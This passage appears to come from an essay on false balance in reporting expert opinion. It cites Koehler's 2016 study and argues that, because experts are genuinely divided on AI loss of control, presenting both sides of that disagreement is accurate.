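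Publishing the number of participants on each side doesn't fully prevent readers from misjudging how divided a group is. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many economists had taken each side on various questions. Those who also read a comment from an economist on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from questions that divided them. If 36 of 40 participants support a sentence, a report that prints one paragraph from each side may make the group look evenly split. The organisers could repeat the numbers beside each paragraph, but Koehler's result suggests that this would only partly help.

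Most of this research concerns questions on which a large majority of experts agree, such as whether people are warming the climate. On those questions, readers who conclude that scientists are divided have been misled. But experts on AI are divided about loss of control, so a reader who becomes less certain after learning this has understood correctly. A unanimous statement might well persuade more people, but only by giving them a false picture of what the experts think.
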